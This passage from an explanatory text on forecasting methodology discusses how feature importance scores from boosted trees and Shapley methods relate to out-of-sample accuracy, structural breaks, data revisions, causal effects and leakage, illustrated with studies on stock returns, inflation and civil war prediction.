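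A change in volatility can make the scores diverge even if the slope stays the same. If the oil price was calm during training and its standard deviation later doubles, V quadruples, and so does the benefit of a correctly learned slope. A predictor ranked near the bottom in-sample may then matter most when forecasting is hardest. Boosted trees would capture only part of this benefit, because their predictions stop changing above the highest threshold and below the lowest.

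Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change over time. In the formula, a change in V alters the benefit even without a break. If the slope halves while the standard deviation doubles, a retrained model gets the same benefit from the predictor as before. A forecaster who only tests whether the slope has changed can therefore miss a loss of accuracy, or worry about a break that does no harm once the model has adapted.

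Overfitting and breaks look alike in a single average over the test period, but usually differ over time. An overfitted predictor tends to worsen forecasts from the first test month, while a predictor affected by a break improves them at first and worsens them later.

Short stretches can mislead, as an example in the software documentation, PyPI's *anatomy*, shows. The simulated outcome is the sum of three equally important predictors plus noise, and the relationship never changes. The models train on the first 100 observations and forecast the next 400 one at a time, with a refit each time. Over the full period, all three predictors clearly lower the error of both a random forest and a linear regression:

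| Part of the root mean squared error | Random forest | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecasts | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Predictor 1 | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Predictor 2 | −0.33 | −0.39 |
| Predictor 3 | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| Total | 1.13 | 0.93 |

In the first ten days, however, predictor 3 raised the error by 0.12 for the forest and by 0.32 for the regression. The noise happened to run against predictor 3 for a few days, and neither model had failed, so ten bad forecasts are weak evidence of a break.

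### Stock returns: predictors that stopped helping

The most detailed forecasting evidence from boosted trees comes from Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. For every month from January 1973 to December 2021, they used XGBoost to forecast which fifth of the market each stock's return would fall into. The predictors were 207 company and share characteristics, divided into 20 groups. Each month they retrained the model on the previous 13 years and tuned its settings on the last three.

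They then formed a portfolio that bought the stocks forecast to be in the top fifth and bet against those forecast to be in the bottom fifth. Its annual Sharpe ratio (the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of returns) was 1.80 before trading costs, compared with 0.47 for the whole stock market. When they trained XGBoost to forecast the size of the return instead of the fifth it would fall in, the ratio was 0.71. A predictor's contribution is therefore specific to the forecasting task, even when the data and the algorithm stay the same.

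They used the Shapley rule to divide the Sharpe ratio among the groups of predictors. For each set of groups an investor might know, they built a portfolio from the resulting forecasts and calculated its Sharpe ratio. An investor who knows none of the groups holds the whole market. Here a positive contribution is good, and the 20 contributions add up to 1.33, the difference between the Sharpe ratio of the portfolio that uses all the groups and that of the market.

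Over the full period, the largest contributions came from risk (0.35), earnings (0.20), seasonal momentum (0.16) and momentum (0.15). The risk group includes a stock's volatility and its sensitivity to the market, while momentum covers recent price trends. Splitting the period in two gives a different picture:

| Group | Contribution, 1973–2002 | Contribution, 2003–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.60 | 0.04 |
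| Earnings | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Momentum | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Seasonal momentum | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Investment | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| All 20 groups | 2.08 | 0.18 |

After 2002, 11 of the 20 groups lowered the Sharpe ratio. In five-year windows, risk and momentum were often among the largest contributors until the early 2000s, but later they often did considerable harm. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that investors may have learned about the patterns from academic research and traded on them until they disappeared. That would be a structural break caused by the forecasts' success.

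Their results do not include an in-sample ranking, so they cannot show how much gain still came from splits on risk and momentum after 2002. But the trees probably kept splitting on those groups, because the training data for a January 2003 forecast came entirely from years in which the groups had helped, and the last of those years did not leave the 13-year window until 2016.

The investor could not have foreseen the break from a loss attribution either, because at the end of 2002 risk and momentum had a 30-year record of improving out-of-sample forecasts. Such a record is much better evidence than gain, but it can reveal a break only after the forecasts have worsened.

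The collapse was somewhat less severe than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the market's Sharpe ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.77 between the two periods, which accounts for about a quarter of the fall in the total contribution. Second, the result for momentum depends on the measure. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also divided up the portfolio's alpha, the part of its return that common risk factors do not explain. With a six-factor model, momentum added 4.2 percentage points a year to alpha before 2003 and 1.0 afterwards, while risk added 6.5 and then 1.4, so both groups became much less useful but not harmful.

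### Disconnecting one group at a time

The full Shapley calculation, with 20 groups, 588 months, about 2,000 stocks a month and 100 orderings of the groups, took about 176 trillion model evaluations and 580 core-months of computing. The same calculation for a monthly inflation model with 12 predictors, 120 forecasts, 240 background months and 100 orderings needs only about 35 million evaluations.

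Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared their method with a cheaper one that sets all predictors in a group to their midpoint, keeps the other groups as they are and records the fall in performance. The two methods divided the same six-factor alpha of 19.45% a year:

| Group | Shapley contribution | Fall in alpha when disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4.34 | 7.94 |
| Momentum | 3.25 | 3.86 |
| Earnings | 2.72 | 3.39 |
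| Seasonal momentum | 2.38 | 1.73 |
| Profitability | 0.61 | 2.28 |
| R&D | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| All 20 groups | 19.45 | 27.68 |

The falls add up to 8 points more than the alpha, and five of the groups have opposite signs under the two methods. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that the Shapley version is more accurate and worth the extra computation. It is the right choice for dividing the total exactly. Disconnecting one group is still useful for measuring how much worse this model would perform if that group's data failed while everything else still worked. Like permutation scores, these measurements need not add up to the total.

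The rankings also agree more closely than the totals do. Both methods put risk, momentum and earnings in the top three, in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 20 groups is 0.78. A forecaster who only wants to know which groups matter most could start with in-sample importance, which takes less computation, but it can't be relied on to show whether R&D data help or hurt forecasts.

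### Data that no forecaster had at the time

Walk-forward evaluation can still use information from the future if the data have changed since publication. Statistical agencies revise many economic series for years. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, for example, put economic growth in the first quarter of 2022 at −1.4%, then −1.5% a month later, and then −1.6%. An analyst who downloads the series today gets only the latest figures.

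In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) examined how data revisions affect forecasts of US consumer-price (CPI) inflation. They used an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that keeps every published version of a series. With nine predictors and data from 2000 to 2026, they trained one set of models on the figures available at the time and another on today's revised figures. They refitted every model each month and made 208 forecasts three months ahead.

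They tested gradient boosting among other methods but computed importance only for a random forest. The scores are mean absolute SHAP values, in percentage points of inflation, so they measure the forest's reliance on a predictor, not accuracy. The table leaves out the four predictors that matter least for the comparison.

| Predictor | Real-time data, in-sample | Real-time data, out-of-sample | Revised data, in-sample | Revised data, out-of-sample |
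|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current CPI inflation | 0.761 | 0.834 | 0.331 | 0.223 |
| Growth in payroll jobs | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.600 | 0.214 |
| PCE inflation | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.546 | 0.778 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.012 | 0.072 |
| Economic growth | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.117 |

On real-time data, unemployment's score is four times as high out of sample as in sample, and its rank rises from fifth to third. The score for payroll jobs is half as high out of sample as in sample. On revised data, payroll jobs rank first in sample but third out of sample.

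The in-sample scores come from a single forest trained on the whole period, while the out-of-sample scores average over many forests, the earliest trained on only 60 months of data. The single forest's training data included the collapse and recovery of employment in 2020 and 2021 and the surge in inflation that followed, so those events could affect its predictions for every month. The forests trained before the pandemic had no data on them. That probably explains much of the difference for payroll jobs. Overfitting, which a SHAP score cannot detect, has little to do with these shifts.

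The forest predicted inflation less accurately than a no-change forecast, which is a reason to be careful with all the scores. Its typical error on real-time data was 0.92 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast uses only current CPI inflation, which has a score of 0.834 in the forest.

### What explains the swing in PCE inflation?

The Federal Reserve prefers PCE inflation to the CPI as a measure of consumer prices. In the table, PCE inflation's out-of-sample score ranks first of nine on revised data, at 0.778, but sixth on real-time data, at 0.039. Agyekum and Obese argue that the first published PCE figures are so unreliable that the forest learns not to rely on them, and that the high score on revised data mostly reflects hindsight.

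Changes in the price index's base year seem at least as likely an explanation. In their data, revisions changed annual PCE inflation by 1.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which is implausibly large for a series that usually lies between 1% and 3%. The agency occasionally moves the base year, which shifts the whole index. Suppose the index stood at 120 a year ago and has since risen 2%, to 122.4. If a new base year lowers all levels by a tenth, the new figure is 110.2. Comparing it with the old 120 gives inflation of −8.2%, and the error repeats for 12 months.

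The revisions are consistent with false jumps caused by base-year changes. A later base year lowers a price index but raises measured real output, and the average revision is positive for PCE inflation and negative for economic growth (−1.8 points). The CPI, whose base has not changed, has revisions with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. If the false jumps also reached the real-time predictors, the forest correctly ignored the PCE column, but a careful forecaster at the time would have had usable PCE data. The twentyfold swing would then mostly reflect a data error and be weak evidence about the effect of ordinary revisions.

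The swing also looks smaller when PCE and CPI inflation are taken together. They measure nearly the same thing, like the oil and petrol prices, and the forest shifts from one to the other. Their combined score is 0.87 on real-time data and 1.00 on revised data. That shift also explains why accuracy hardly changed, with a typical error of 0.92 on real-time data and 0.90 on revised data.

Switching between real-time and revised data changed the ranking of predictors more than switching between in-sample and out-of-sample scores. Across all nine predictors, the in-sample and out-of-sample rankings have a rank correlation of 0.82 on real-time data and 0.78 on revised data. The out-of-sample rankings on real-time and revised data have a rank correlation of only 0.65 with each other. Analysts who compute gain on a freshly downloaded data set have the same problem, and using permutation importance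 or SAGE on that data does not remove it.

Gradient boosting forecast much better than the forest at longer horizons. Six months ahead, its typical error on real-time data was 0.91, compared with 1.28 for the forest and 1.29 for the no-change forecast. That would make it the more interesting model to explain, but its error rose by only 0.04 between the three-month and six-month horizons, while the error of the no-change forecast rose by 0.48. Before explaining a model with this pattern, an analyst should check that each training set excludes outcomes from after the forecast date. At a six-month horizon, the outcomes for the latest predictors are not yet known, and training on those outcomes by mistake would make a flexible model look very accurate.

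### When the rankings agree

The formula for a linear predictor suggests that in-sample importance and forecasting contribution will agree when relationships and volatility are stable and there is enough data to limit overfitting. In the simulation with three equal predictors, ranking them by the average size of their contribution to the forecasts gave the same order as ranking them by how much they reduced error. The stock study also includes stable cases. For example, the investment group contributed about as much to the Sharpe ratio after 2002 as before.

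Agreement is also more useful if the model forecasts well. *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, from the Bank of England, sets out a workflow in which the analyst compares the models' forecasts before examining feature importance, and then runs statistical tests based on Shapley values. When the paper applies this workflow to changes in US unemployment one year ahead, gradient boosting and neural networks forecast better than linear models. The paper links their advantage to their flexibility in capturing relationships that are nonlinear or change over time. If so, a linear model's importance scores could miss predictors that matter only in some periods.

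A simple test of this kind regresses the actual outcomes on the predictors' SHAP values in new data. In an additive model with uncorrelated contributions, each predictor's coefficient is the ratio from the section on partial dependence, so it is again 1 for A if its link is unchanged, 1/3 if it has weakened, and 0 for B. When the coefficient is near 1, a predictor with a high SHAP score also contributes a lot to accuracy.

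The regression also gives a margin of error, which rankings lack. With 24 independent test months and a noise variance of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.06 for A and 0.26 for B. That would be precise enough to show that A's effect had shrunk to a third. For B, it would be enough to rule out a coefficient of 1, but only barely enough to rule out 1/2, the point at which a contribution starts to help. With overlapping twelve-month inflation figures, the same precision would take a longer test.

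## Can a high importance score be read as a cause?

A high importance score means that a model uses a predictor, or that the predictor helps the model forecast. It does not mean that changing the predictor would change the outcome. As long as nobody intervenes, a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, and a variable that is neither but is correlated with it can all have the same score.

Suppose the outcomes in the six-observation example are a building's electricity use. Predictor A could be the switch for a heater that uses 6 units. It could also be a warning light that comes on when use exceeds 5 units, or an "open" sign that staff put up when they arrive and turn on their equipment. The data are the same in all three cases, and so are A's gain (54), permutation importance (18) and refit importance (9). But switching A from 0 to 1 by hand adds 6 units if A is the heater switch and nothing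 if A is the light or the sign.

Better out-of-sample measurement does not show whether a predictor is a cause, because new observations come from the same building, where the light and the sign still go along with high electricity use. A longer test only measures that association more precisely. Relying more on likely causes also does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering of tabular* (2026), one adjustment to TabPFN, the pretrained network from the section on permutation importance, shifted importance towards variables that come before the outcome in a causal diagram. For complications after surgery, the ratio of these variables' importance to that of the other predictors rose from 0.21 to 0.45, but the predictions did not improve.

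In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew a subscription. Discounts, advertising spending and the number of bugs a customer reported had the highest SHAP importance. In the simulation, advertising and bug reports had no effect on renewals. Discounts had a small positive effect, but the model learned a negative one. The model could still be useful for forecasting revenue, but a manager who used it to increase renewals would pay for advertising that has no effect and cut discounts that help.

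### Four small causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Lost accuracy in the table is the share of the outcome's variance that the best linear model no longer explains without the predictor. Demand, the interest rate and every noise term have a variance of 1 in the two inflation examples.

| Diagram | Equations | Outcome to predict | Predictor | Accuracy lost without it | Effect of raising it by 1 |
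|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey ← demand → inflation | survey = demand + noise; inflation = 2·demand + noise | Inflation | Survey | 40% | 0 |
| Interest rate → spending → inflation | spending = −rate + noise; inflation = spending + noise | Inflation | Interest rate | 0% | −1 |
| Study hours → grade | grade = 40 + 5·hours + noise | Study hours | Grade | 50% | 0 |
| Diabetes → glucose ← carbohydrates | glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise | Diabetes | Carbohydrates | 17% | 0 |

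A predictor can have a high importance score because of a confounder, a variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome. In the first section's example, demand influences both the firms' survey answers and prices. Demand is missing from the data, so the model uses the survey as a proxy, although changing the answers would not change prices. If demand were in the data, an ideal model would not need the survey, but boosted trees might still split on it. In Dillon and colleagues' simulation, advertising depended on how much customers used the product and how recently they had upgraded. Both variables were in the data, yet XGBoost relied on advertising because advertising summarised them in a single column.

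In the first section's example, the interest rate adds nothing once the model includes consumer spending, the mediator through which it works. In a model without spending, the rate gets its correct coefficient of −1. In the subscription example, sales calls raised renewals partly by increasing other contact with the customer, and XGBoost attributed most of the effect to that contact. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values were closer to the calls' true effect.

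A feature can help predict an outcome because it is an effect of that outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who estimates study time from grades. If hours studied have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise in grades has one of 10, each extra grade point raises the estimate by 0.1 hours. Adding 10 points to a student's grade therefore raises the estimate by an hour without changing how long the student studied.

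The same problem occurs with real data. In *Beyond the Numbers*, Neupane, Sapkota and Prajapati (2025) used XGBoost to predict the net profit of ten firms from quarterly reports from Nepal's financial sector. The strongest predictors by SHAP included the money set aside for staff bonuses and income tax. Both are expenses, yet higher amounts raised the predicted profit, probably because profitable firms pay more in bonuses and tax. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) distinguishes variables in health records that cause heart failure from those that result from it.

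Forecasters avoid the most obvious form of this mistake if they use only predictors recorded before the outcome. But they can still make a similar mistake when a predictor reflects expectations. Bond yields may rise today because investors expect inflation next year, so yields can predict inflation without causing it.

**A predictor that corrects another one.** In an example by Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The carbohydrates in the breakfast average 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and are unrelated to diabetes, which 15% of patients have. The noise in the glucose reading has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the reading is 135:

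| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 37% |
| 35 | 99% |
| 60 | 66% |
| 85 | 3% |

A high glucose reading is less likely to indicate diabetes after a large breakfast, because the food explains the reading. Carbohydrate intake alone does not predict diabetes, but adding it to glucose in a linear model raises the explained variance in who has diabetes from 50% to 67%.

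Suppose a model predicts diabetes from a patient's glucose reading and the carbohydrates they ate at breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose, so glucose is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Carbohydrates and diabetes are unrelated among all patients, but among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. Including carbohydrates improves the prediction because it accounts for changes in glucose that diabetes didn't cause. A predictor that removes noise from another predictor like this is called a suppressor. An analyst could misread the association as evidence that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

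### How cc-Shapley removes the false association

Ordinary Shapley values, as Martin and Haufe define them, compare the expected outcome with and without knowledge of a predictor, given what is already known about the others. Their cc-Shapley values (short for "causal context") change how the other predictors enter the calculation. The importance of predictor j in the context of a set S becomes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

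where E is the expected value, Y is the outcome and do(S) means that someone sets the predictors in S from outside, which removes all arrows into them. The method then averages over contexts with the usual Shapley weights.

If a doctor set glucose to 135 with an infusion, the reading would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast, so knowing the breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes. Carbohydrates therefore have a cc-Shapley value of zero. Nothing in the diagram causes the breakfast, so setting it is the same as observing it, and glucose keeps its ordinary value. For a patient with a reading of 135 and a breakfast of 85, the values in percentage points are:

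| Version | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley | −16.8 | +5.2 | −11.6 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +5.2 | +5.2 |

The cc-Shapley values cannot fully explain the prediction because, unlike the ordinary Shapley values, they do not add up to the gap between this patient's risk of 3.4% and the average of 15%. They also do not measure causal effects. Glucose gets credit because it is informative about diabetes, although lowering it with insulin would not cure the disease.

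Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 simulated linear systems with eight predictors each. They compared the first predictor's coefficient alone with its coefficient after the second predictor was added to the model. When the second predictor acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first one's coefficient a lot, while setting it by intervention left the coefficient unchanged. In another simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values made it look protective because the model also contained two blood sugar measurements, but the cc-Shapley values had the right sign.

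They also used real measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one called PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA. Its cc-Shapley values preserved this association, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. This result agrees with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations because the correct importance is unknown.

The method needs a causal diagram without hidden common causes. It also requires two fitted models for every combination of predictor and context, which is impractical for a forecasting model with dozens of predictors.

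### When partial dependence equals a causal effect

The strongest argument for reading a model causally comes from Zhao and Hastie, who noticed that partial dependence has the same formula as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate effects without an experiment. Under the right conditions, the expected outcome if someone sets a predictor X to v is

E[Y | do(X = v)] = average over x of E[Y | X = v, other predictors = x]

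where x runs over the other predictors' values in the whole population. Partial dependence takes the same average of the model's predictions F(v, x). If F equals the true expected outcome, the curve shows the effect of setting X. This applies to the brute-force calculation; Friedman's weighted pass can mix in the effects of correlated predictors.

Four conditions must hold:

1. **The other predictors block all confounding.** They must block every back-door path, meaning every path between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow into X. Including all common causes is the simplest way, but adding a collider can open a path that was blocked.
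2. **None of the other predictors is an effect of X.** Otherwise the model holds fixed something that would change along with X.
3. **The model is accurate.** Its predictions must be close to the true expected outcome in all the cases that the curve averages over.
4. **The data cover those cases.** Zhao and Hastie do not list this among their requirements, but without such data nobody can check the model's accuracy there.

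If A is the heater switch and nothing else influences both A and electricity use, its partial dependence step of 6 is the true effect. B's step of 1.5 is not a true effect, because the model fitted noise. In the interest rate example, the curve for spending has the correct slope of 1. Raising the rate by 1 lowers inflation by 1, but the curve for the rate is flat because spending is an effect of the rate. The conditions can hold for one predictor and fail for another in the same model, so a valid curve for one predictor does not justify a causal ranking of all of them.

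Zhao and Hastie used partial dependence curves to study how house prices respond to air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other predictors, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that adjusting for these predictors removes all confounding. The curves from boosted trees and two other tree methods suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, when prices drop. Because the three methods share the same data and assumptions, their agreement cannot rule out a hidden confounder, and Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

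Houses further from the city's employment centres were more expensive overall, but with the other predictors held fixed, a random forest predicted higher prices for houses very close to the centres. Location can affect crime and other local conditions, so holding these fixed leaves out part of its effect on price. The second comparison therefore estimates the direct effect of distance, while someone deciding where to put a new suburb would need the total effect.

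### A forecasting model with many lags

A typical inflation model contains several lags of each series, so most predictors have later predictors among their effects. Take the rule

inflation next month = 0.8 · inflation this month + 0.1 · oil price change this month + noise

where oil price changes are independent of everything before them. A one-point rise in oil this month raises inflation next month by 0.1, and an accurate model's curve has that slope. A one-point rise two months earlier raises next month's inflation by 0.1·0.8², or 0.064. Its curve is flat, however, because the model also has this month's inflation, which already contains the effect. To estimate the 0.064, the analyst needs a separate model without predictors from after the earlier oil price change.

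Even the latest values can fail to meet this condition. Oil prices may change petrol prices within the same month, and a partial dependence curve for oil prices that holds petrol prices fixed leaves out the effect oil has on inflation through petrol.

Confounding is harder to fix, especially for policy. Suppose the central bank has an early signal of inflation that is missing from the model, and raises the interest rate in response:

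rate = signal + noise

inflation = 2·signal − 0.5·rate + noise

If the signal and the noise in the rate both have a variance of 1, a model with only the rate learns a slope of +0.5, although the true effect is −0.5. Discounts had the wrong sign in the subscription model for the same reason. Salespeople offered larger discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave, and the data did not include how much each customer needed the product. Making the forecasts more accurate would not correct either sign, because the false slope is the best one for forecasting.

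The data also rarely include every combination that partial dependence uses, such as expensive oil with cheap petrol, so a model can predict real cases accurately and still produce a wrong curve.

The conditions for reading a high score as a cause are most plausible for a predictor that changes for reasons unrelated to the rest of the economy. In the subscription simulation, XGBoost captured the effect of the regional economy well because the simulation made the regional economy independent of every other cause of renewal. Few monthly economic series are that independent of the other causes of the outcome.

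### Shapley values that use the causal diagram

Several versions of Shapley values use a causal diagram in the calculation. Suppose the interest rate is 1 unit above its average, spending is 1 unit below its average, and the model correctly forecasts inflation from spending alone. The inflation forecast is then 1 unit below its average.

| Version | Interest rate | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | −1 |
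| Causal Shapley | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | −1 | 0 |

Despite its name, interventional SHAP sets the model's inputs and ignores how they influence one another. Causal Shapley values, proposed by Heskes and colleagues, let the other predictors respond when one is set. Setting the rate lowers spending, so the rate gets some of the credit. Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed by Frye and colleagues, always reveal causes before their effects, so the rate gets all the credit.

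Causal Shapley values do not solve the breakfast problem. Martin and Haufe calculated that these values still give carbohydrates a negative role in predicting diabetes, because raising carbohydrates lowers the model's prediction. Asymmetric Shapley values do better, giving carbohydrates zero and glucose all the credit if the model is the best possible one. Do-Shapley, a version by Jung and colleagues, uses the actual outcome instead of the prediction and gives both variables zero. Martin and Haufe consider this a weakness because glucose is informative, but zero is the right answer for someone choosing an intervention, since neither variable causes diabetes.

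All of these values depend on the diagram. If the arrow ran from spending to the interest rate, asymmetric Shapley would give the whole −1 to spending. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the diagram from data instead of assuming it. In a synthetic test where diet and sleep affected body mass index but mental health did not, it correctly gave zero to mental health and more to diet and sleep. On medical data with unknown effects, the paper checked its rankings by adding predictors from the highest-ranked down and measuring accuracy. This tests how useful a ranking is for prediction, so it cannot confirm that the top predictors are causes. Learning a diagram also has limits, since data on A and electricity use alone cannot distinguish the heater from the light without further assumptions.

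### Estimating one effect at a time

Estimators built for causal effects start with one predictor and a list of variables to control for. Double machine learning, one of the most flexible, takes three steps. To estimate the effect of the interest rate on inflation, the analyst would:

1. Train a model to predict the rate from the controls, and take the residuals.
2. Train another model to predict inflation from the same controls, and take those residuals.
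3. Regress the inflation residuals on the rate residuals.

The result is

effect = average of (rate residual × inflation residual) / average of (rate residual)²

Either of the first two models can be a boosted tree model. The analyst computes the residuals on data not used to train the models, so that overfitting does not distort the result. Unlike an importance score, the estimate has a sign, a unit (points of inflation per point of interest rate) and a standard error. To estimate the total effect, the analyst should control for common causes of the interest rate and inflation, but not for effects of the rate, such as later spending.

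In the subscription simulation, double machine learning gave no evidence that advertising affects renewals (p = 0.85), although advertising was among XGBoost's top three predictors. For discounts, its estimate was large and negative, while the true effect was small and positive, because the data still lacked customers' need for the product. *Psychological and technological predictors of the physical activity intention-behavior gap* describes the method's estimates as unbiased, but they can be unbiased only if the data include all confounders.

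Importance scores are also a poor way to choose controls. A variable can strongly predict the interest rate without affecting inflation except through the rate, or predict inflation without influencing the rate, and neither kind of variable is a confounder. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the Shapley rule to the bias that remains when an analyst controls for only some variables. The calculation assumes that controlling for all the measured variables would remove the bias, so it cannot detect an unmeasured confounder.

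Dillon and colleagues think it is generally safer to include a control when its role is unclear, because omitting a confounder can make an effect appear where none exists. But including a collider such as glucose can do the same. When important confounders are missing, they recommend an experiment or another source of random variation, such as an email that encourages randomly chosen customers to try a new feature.

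### Importance and estimated effects side by side

Ghazwani, Alghazwani and Hani (2026), in *Mechanism-informed machine learning for interpretable drug release prediction and virtual formulation intervention*, compared importance with causal effect for injectable drugs that a polymer releases slowly. Their data had 3,783 measurements from 181 release profiles, and XGBoost explained 98% of the variance in the amount released. Across predictors, SHAP importance had a correlation of 0.76 with the predictors' simple correlations with release, but only 0.02 with the estimated effects of changing the predictors.

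Part of this gap arises because the predictors include the amounts released after 6, 12 and 24 hours, which are early readings of the outcome, not ingredients that a manufacturer can adjust. The estimated effects may also be wrong. The causal diagram, which Ghazwani and colleagues initially drew by hand, has an arrow from the time of measurement to the amount released in the first six hours, although measuring later cannot change what the polymer released earlier. The near-zero correlation is good evidence that the two rankings differ, but not that the effect ranking is correct.

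*Integrating Nonindividual Patient Features in Machine Learning Models of Hospital-Onset Bacteremia* (Vazquez Guillamet, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both importance rankings and causal estimates for the same risk factors. The study used XGBoost to predict bloodstream infections among 34,855 patients, 1.6% of whom developed one. The ten most important predictors included the number of doctors and nurses a patient saw each day and whether the room's previous occupant had received certain antibiotics. A causal version of XGBoost estimated that more staff contact raised the risk by 0.7 percentage points and the previous occupant's antibiotics raised it by 0.4.

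Both effects would be large next to an average risk of 1.6%. However, the reported confidence interval for staff contact, 0.3 to 0.5, excludes the estimate itself, which must be an error. Vazquez Guillamet and colleagues also suggest that sicker patients may need more specialists. If the model's controls do not fully capture how ill patients are, limiting staff contact could leave infections unchanged and make care worse.

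## Does a plausible ranking show that a model is sound?

Analysts often defend a model by pointing out that its top predictors make sense. An economist may trust an inflation model's forecasts more if wage growth, the oil price and the interest rate rank highest. In this section, a model is sound if it will forecast new data about as accurately as it did in its reported tests. A plausible ranking is evidence of soundness only to the extent that sound models produce plausible rankings more often than unsound models do.

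### How far a plausible ranking should raise confidence

Suppose 90% of sound models and 70% of unsound ones have a plausible ranking, and a forecaster starts out thinking that a model has a 50% chance of being sound. By Bayes' rule, the chance after seeing a plausible ranking is

0.9·0.5 / (0.9·0.5 + 0.7·0.5) = 0.56

and after an implausible one it is

0.1·0.5 / (0.1·0.5 + 0.3·0.5) = 0.25

These rates are illustrative, but they show that an implausible ranking can be a useful warning even when a plausible one is only weak evidence that a model is sound. By comparison, if 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones passed a test, passing it would raise the chance that a model is sound from 0.50 to 0.82.

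The two rates are probably close, because the analyst usually chose predictors that experts already link to the outcome. If all twelve predictors of inflation come from economics textbooks, even a random ranking puts a plausible one at the top. A ranking is more informative if the candidates also include implausible predictors.

Familiar predictors also fit past data in models that forecast badly. Freight costs can rank first in an inflation model long after their link to inflation has disappeared, just as A keeps its gain of 54.

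An analyst can also find a story to fit most rankings. If oil ranks first, the story is that energy costs drive prices, and if the interest rate ranks first, it is that monetary policy does. Caraker and colleagues found that retraining often reorders overlapping predictors, so an analyst who dislikes one ranking can try another seed. If the rankings from different seeds were independent, 97% of unsound models would produce a plausible one within three attempts, as would 99.9% of sound models. Finding a plausible ranking would then raise the forecaster's confidence that the model is sound only from 0.50 to 0.51.

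### Data scientists and scrambled charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how readily data scientists accept such charts. They surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using census data on who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw charts for either a LightGBM model explained with SHAP or an additive model. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the predictors' names rearranged so that the least important ones appeared most important.

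Both groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. One participant who saw scrambled SHAP charts linked education, full-time work and marriage in a story that "makes actual sense". The scrambled charts lowered confidence in the model itself, but the two groups' ratings of whether it was ready for use did not differ significantly. Few people in either group voiced suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready, and those with more machine-learning experience were more cautious.

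The survey is good evidence that people can explain almost any ranking. But it used only two models, so it does not show how often unsound models produce plausible rankings.

In a smaller study with 11 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues planted an error in the data by setting the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values. The models then predicted a jump in income at 38. Only four participants questioned it. One participant was not sure why the jump was there but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Age is a sensible predictor of income, so a high rank for age would not have revealed the error.

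### Leakage behind respectable predictors

The planted error is an example of leakage, a link between predictors and outcome that comes from data collection or preparation and will be absent when the model is used. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 22 reviews that reported leakage, covering 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They consider this a lower bound. Later that year, in AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, they added a cancer paper in *Nature*, which had over 600 citations before anyone found the error, and a study that predicted hit songs.

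Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on forecasting civil wars. Four of them claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, and only those four had leakage. One of the four, *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016), used a random forest. Another, by Wang (2019), used boosted trees on the same data. The table compares both with an older logistic regression by Hegre and Sambanis.

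| Study | Model | AUC with leakage | AUC after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Wang | Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Wang | Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Wang's scores come from random splits. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the earlier years and tested on the later ones, the score for boosted trees fell to 0.75 and the score for logistic regression only to 0.80.

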